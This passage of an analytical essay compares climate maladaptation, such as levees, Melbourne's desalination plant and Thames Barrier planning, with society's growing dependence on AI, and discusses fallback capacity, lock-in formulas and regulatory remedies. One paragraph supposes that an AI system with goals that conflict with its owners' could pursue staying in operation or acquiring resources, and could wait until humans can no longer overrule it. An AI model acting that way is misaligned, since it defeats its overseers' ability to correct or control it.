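The model measures both amounts against the person's original goals. Under its assumptions, as the adviser gains influence, a person who stops following the advice can achieve less and less, even though their goals have not changed. The index therefore includes this loss of fallback capacity, but subtracts a credit for help from a benevolent adviser.

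Suppose someone could achieve 100 alone before using the adviser. After some years they can achieve 110 with it but only 70 without it. The index is −10, which suggests that they have gained power, although they have lost 30 of what they could do alone. A society that tracked only its total output could miss the same kind of loss. The model also leaves out that the adviser might change what the person wants, in which case they might not regard the result as a loss.

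## What the climate and AI cases share and where they differ

Someone who can do more with an AI adviser but less without one resembles a town that grows rich behind a levee. Both are better off until the adviser becomes unavailable or the levee fails. The table compares the three climate cases with four kinds of adjustment to AI. Researchers have studied these cases separately, so the comparison is an inference.

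| Response | Protection gained | Vulnerability added | Who bears it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne's desalination plant | Up to 150 billion litres of water a year in a drought | Higher bills and reliance on the plant, though people still save water | Poorer households and the Bunurong community | Water orders change yearly, but payments run until 2039 |
| Levees, embankments and seawalls | Far fewer ordinary floods | More people and property in reach of a rare flood, and sinking land | People behind the walls and on neighbouring shores | Silt can rebuild land in a few years, but people already live and farm there |
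| Air conditioning | Far fewer deaths on hot days | Hotter streets, emissions and a strained power grid | People who work outdoors or can't afford cooling | Clean power removes most of the emissions, but cities still need cooling |
| AI assistance in skilled work | Better results while the AI is on | Learners gain less skill; no study has shown a lasting loss among experts | Learners, and later the people who rely on them | Experts can retrain, but learners have to start from the beginning |
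| AI that defends networks or checks work | Finds flaws faster than people can | Hijackers can use the tools, and AI checkers can share blind spots | Customers and the public | Owners can limit a tool's access quickly, but rebuild human review slowly |
| Income paid from AI profits | Money for people who lose their jobs | Governments may avoid restraining AI companies (untested) | People with no wage to fall back on | Fairly easy while most people work, much harder afterwards |
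| Everyday reliance on an AI service | Quicker routine work | Sudden loss of the service | Staff and the people they serve | Agencies switched suppliers in days to months, but few have tried working without AI |

The evidence of added vulnerability is strongest for levees among the climate cases, and for people still learning a skill among the AI cases. The people harmed in the two domains need different remedies. Planners could compensate neighbours if a seawall diverts floodwater onto their land, but a student who copies answers from a chatbot mainly needs someone to explain beforehand which skills they will not learn.

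In most rows, the protection is easier to remove than the arrangements people have made around it. Workers could cut through an embankment in days, but the families behind it would have nowhere to go. An agency can switch off a chatbot in minutes, but it can't quickly bring back the knowledge of staff who have retired.

### Which of the five pathways fit AI

Of the five ways in which Barnett and O'Neill say adaptation can do harm, path dependence has the clearest AI counterpart. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an economic model of technological lock-in to people who delegate to AI. Its formula can be written in words:

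benefit to each user = success rate ÷ effort + benefit from other people using AI too

In the model, the success rate eventually falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at recognising them. Suppose someone working by hand succeeds 90 per cent of the time with 3 units of effort, for a benefit of 0.3. The first AI users succeed just as often with 1 unit of effort, for a benefit of 0.9. Once everyone uses AI, the success rate drops to 60 per cent, but each user gains another 0.3 because colleagues and customers use it too. The benefit is still 0.9, so nobody has a reason to stop using AI.

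The formula assigns a wrong result a value of zero but doesn't count any further loss it causes. If users lost money on every error, they would go back to checking the work much sooner. This kind of lock-in is therefore most likely where errors go unnoticed or someone else bears the loss.

AI can also give people less reason to cope for themselves, and the evidence for this is better than in Melbourne. Households there kept saving water after the desalination plant opened, whereas people in Liu's randomised trials gave up sooner once they lost the AI. Choices about AI can also have a high opportunity cost. For example, a school that chose the ordinary chatbot from the Turkish experiment would have passed up the better tutoring version.

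The climate and AI cases are less alike in who is burdened. Poor households often bear the burden of climate protection that mainly helps others, but AI sometimes helps the least experienced people most, as it did among the Norwegian doctors while it was switched on. People who can't afford a human lawyer or doctor may still suffer most from an AI's mistakes, since nobody else will check its advice.

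Higher emissions are the maladaptation pathway that applies least well to AI. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, but their emissions do not explain why anyone becomes dependent on AI. The pathway is more useful if it is broadened to mean a response that strengthens the danger it is meant to reduce.

### Adding fallback capacity to the flood formula

A version of the formula for expected flood losses can describe dependence on AI:

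expected loss = chance of failure × functions delegated × share people cannot take back

The last term is the part of the work that fallback capacity does not cover. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Early delegation | Later delegation | Later, with more fallback capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Functions delegated | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Share people cannot take back | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
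| Expected yearly loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Loss in one failure | 4 | 90 | 40 |

From the first column to the second, the AI becomes ten times more reliable, but the expected loss more than doubles because a single failure does over 20 times as much damage. Better engineering could bring the expected loss back to 0.4 by cutting the chance of failure to about 0.44 per cent, but a single failure would still cause a loss of 90. Keeping enough skilled people to take back 60 per cent of the work also brings the expected loss down to 0.4, and it reduces the loss from a single failure to 40.

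The formula leaves out the benefits of delegation. If each function brought in only 0.05 a year, the 80 extra functions would bring in 4, far more than the 0.5 rise in expected loss. Delegating would then be worthwhile on average, provided society could recover from losing 90 at once.

Expected loss ignores whether failures happen together. If 100 separate systems each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, about one would fail in a typical year, and the organisation that lost it could get help from the others. If all 100 functions ran on one model with the same chance of failing, nothing would go wrong in most years, but when the model failed, all 100 would fail at once. The expected loss is the same in both cases. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that entire sectors may come to rely on similar models from a handful of companies, which would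 create a single point of failure.

The formula has a deeper problem when the threat can act deliberately. A storm is no more likely to arrive because a town has stopped practising evacuations, but an attacker who hijacks an AI tool can wait until nobody is able to take the work back. An AI system might do the same if it pursued a goal that conflicted with its owners' wishes. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that staying in operation or acquiring resources could help a system complete its task even if neither was its goal, though they do not think every capable system would behave this way. If one did, a 1 per cent failure rate measured while people could overrule the system might not hold once they could not.

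### Where AI differs from a flood

Buying AI services helps pay for stronger AI, whereas building a seawall does not noticeably raise the sea. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400 per cent in a year. A bank that buys AI to detect AI-written fraud adds slightly to the money available for developing more capable models, which fraudsters may also use. Air conditioning is a closer parallel, because it adds to the warming that increases demand for it.

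One bank's purchase makes almost no difference, and much of the money for new models comes from investors. But they invest partly because they expect customers to keep buying.

AI can also build up the abilities that dependence might erode. An AI tutor can teach students mathematics, and might even train doctors to work without AI, whereas a levee can't teach people how to evacuate. The evidence is still modest, since the tutoring chatbot in Turkey did little more than avoid harm. AI can improve its own reliability too, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in the software it runs on, while a levee weakens unless people repair it. People therefore won't necessarily become more vulnerable to AI failures as they use AI more.

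Climate and AI risks also differ in pace. According to the magazine Resources, the greatest climate risks lie decades or even centuries ahead, whereas some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years. Seas rise slowly enough for planners to measure the change and respond. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by about 15 centimetres relative to the land between 1911 and 2018. There is no comparable record of how much work hospitals, banks or ministries could do without AI, and tests would have to keep up with models that change every few months.

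Reducing the danger from AI at its source may be easier than it has been for the climate, because fewer decision-makers would have to agree. *Notes from the other existential risk*, in the newsletter climatexai, observes that billions of people cause emissions, but only a handful of laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for advanced AI. But people may find some of the benefits of AI harder to give up, since AI, unlike fossil fuels, has been promoted as a way to cure cancer.

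The number of AI developers may not stay small. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3, which had been exceptional four years earlier. Societies will therefore need to adapt even if mitigation goes well. Climate campaigners were slow to accept the need for adaptation. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and he changed his mind only later. Evidence that some adaptations do harm is a reason to design them better rather than to neglect them.

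### How water planners keep their options open

The IPCC advises planners to keep their options open, and Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a method for doing so in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They first define success, for example as no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They then estimate when each possible measure would stop meeting that standard, which they call its sell-by date. This date depends on how fast the climate changes, so a rough range, such as 40 to 60 years from now, is good enough.

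The planners draw all the measures on a map that looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends when that measure would no longer meet its goals, and the stations are points where planners could switch to another measure. Planners can spot lock-in before they build anything, because the line for a measure that causes it leads to a point with no useful connections to other measures. The plan also lists signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which planners have to act.

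Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. As the sea rises, the lake will no longer drain into it by gravity. The Dutch could let the lake rise too, which would require higher dikes but store more water for droughts. Or they could use very large pumps to keep the lake at its present level, which would rule out storing extra water by raising it. Choosing pumps to prevent floods could therefore remove a good way of dealing with droughts decades later.

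The researchers simplified this case a great deal and present it as an illustration. They also accept that following one plan for a few years cannot prove that a planning method works, since there is no second country with the same problems and a different plan to compare it with.

### The Thames Barrier and the cost of waiting

London has used a similar approach since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against storm tides, works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for later this century, from upgrading the barrier to building a new one downstream. The agency has to choose one by 2040 and have it working by 2070. Until it decides, it plans to secure the right to use the land each option would need, because others want to build on it.

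According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people behind them. It checks for change every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. One indicator, the number of times the Thames Barrier closes, has a clear limit. The agency wants to average no more than 50 closures a year because the barrier needs maintenance between them. Raising the walls upstream reduces closures because the walls can then hold back higher tides without the barrier. The plan sets the height of each wall but lets the deadline move, so builders do the same work sooner if the sea rises faster.

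The first full review changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the review brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for the choice about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Two options had looked best in 2012, but the review found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, so the agency kept every option open.

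Even the revised plan may be too slow. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, said that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it is closing more often than engineers expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, in which case work would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and should have started in 2020 to finish by 2050. The official timetable has no room for delay either, since 30 years after a decision in 2040 is 2070.

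Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the barrier could close 50 times a year by 2035. Some officials also doubt that the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners have to take part. Monitoring has given London earlier warning, but a city can keep its options open for so long that it runs out of time to carry them out.

The plan has not stopped people from settling behind the defences. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the population of the protected area grew by 14 per cent, the number of homes by 17 per cent and their total value by 61 per cent. Most of the rise in value came from higher prices rather than additional homes. The agency has warned against ground-floor homes near the barrier, and Greenwich Council's draft plan proposes taller buildings there. People on upper floors are less vulnerable to a flood, but tall buildings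 can bring more people to the area.

### Triggers for dependence on AI

Some writers on AI policy already want to borrow this approach. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to draw on adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends planning from the start how to revise or reverse each AI policy, because early measures can commit a society to a course that is hard to change with later rules. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policy options for Europe with five possible futures in mind, ranging from stalled progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

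The leading AI companies also use triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). These promises mainly concern which models the companies build and release, so they are mostly mitigation. Mengesha criticises the companies for planning far less for what happens if prevention fails.

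Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file what they would do in a given emergency, when, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry could then look for gaps and overlaps, such as ten hospitals all planning to borrow the same standby radiologists.

A trigger for dependence would have to leave enough time to respond:

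trigger = lowest acceptable fallback capacity + yearly decline × years needed to respond

Suppose a hospital must always be able to read half of its scans without AI, and training a radiologist takes five years. If the share it can read without AI falls by 5 percentage points a year, the hospital has to start training more radiologists when that share reaches 75 per cent. If the share falls by 10 points a year, it has to start at 100 per cent, before it has lost any capacity.

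The main obstacle to using the Thames method for AI is that a new model can change how a profession works within months, while people still take years to train. A hospital that waits for a clear signal may act too late, so it may have to keep training people while everything seems to be going well.

### Practice, drills, suppliers and limits

Organisations can preserve fallback capacity by having staff regularly work without AI and by running drills that simulate an AI failure. They can also contract with several suppliers and limit automation in jobs where mistakes are dangerous.

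Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate in *The enrichment paradox* how much unaided practice would help. In their model, people's skill grows when they practise and fades when they delegate, and they delegate more as AI outperforms them. In the model, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI leaves them with 92 per cent more skill than they would have without the requirement. Periodic AI failures also preserve skill, because people then have to do the work themselves. If so, people who use a very reliable AI might need planned drills to replace the practice that breakdowns used to provide.

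The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers are not a sound basis for policy. Park and colleagues based the rate at which doctors lose skill on a single disputed result, the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics. Their rate gives the 21 per cent decline in 12 weeks if the doctors delegated everything, but the doctors still carried out every examination, some of them without AI. At that rate, someone who delegated everything would lose almost two-thirds of their skill in a year. The Japanese colonoscopy study found no decline after three years.

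The model also predicts a sudden collapse in human skill once AI reaches roughly 85 per cent of expert ability. GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023 by the paper's scores, so if the model is right, the collapse should already have begun in some professions.

Some laws require parts of these remedies. The American rule on pilot training made airlines include practice in manual flying. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their plans for continuing when important computer systems fail, and to prepare a way to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. These duties can cover AI services. But a bank can comply by preparing to move to another supplier, so the law protects it better against losing one company's AI than against losing the staff who could work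 without AI.

The EU's AI Act will add a different protection once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Organisations that use AI to decide who gets a loan or a job, for example, will have to appoint trained people with the authority to overrule it. This could prevent many bad decisions, but a bank might still have too few staff to assess all its loans by hand, because a few supervisors can oversee a system that does the work of hundreds of people. *Lessons from complexity theory* notes that the Act will be difficult to amend, but that officials can update certain key provisions without rewriting it.

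### Whether the remedies would survive competition

Companies are most likely to keep safeguards that benefit themselves. A second AI supplier can keep a business running during an outage and help it negotiate prices, so many firms will pay for one even if no law requires it. They have less reason to pay for skilled staff, because some of the benefit goes to later employers and the public. Mengesha makes a similar point about standby capacity. Everyone gains from it, but only some organisations pay, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others.

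Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which people contributed to a shared fund to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when people did not know where the danger point lay, even though they would have preferred everyone to cooperate. In the AI case, nobody knows how much fallback capacity a society needs either, so each company can easily convince itself that it has enough.

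How much a rule requiring practice without AI reduces output depends on whether it sets a share of tasks or a share of working hours. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI halves the time, the team needs 50 hours, and a rule that 20 tasks be done by hand raises this to 60. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the team needs only 10 hours, but the same rule raises this to 28, almost three times as many as a rival that ignored the rule would need. If the rule instead required 5 per cent of working hours without AI, it would never reduce output by more than 5 per cent, however good the AI became. Such a rule is much more likely to stay in force, though nobody has shown that 5 per cent would preserve enough skill.

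Competition can also weaken promises that companies have already made. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. The company is at least open about this, but a careless rival could lower the standard for everyone. To counter this pressure, Mengesha suggests giving organisations with good emergency plans better access to government contracts, and making them forfeit a bond if they fail to act as promised. A hospital with a tested fallback plan would then benefit from it even in years when the AI never failed.

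Limits on automation are the hardest to maintain, because companies give up more by obeying them as AI improves. They are most likely to last where nobody can take the work elsewhere. A criminal court does not lose its cases to a faster court in another country, so a parliament could reserve verdicts for human judges for as long as voters supported it. An army has to compete with its rivals, so it would probably accept a limit only if each side could check that the other was obeying it.
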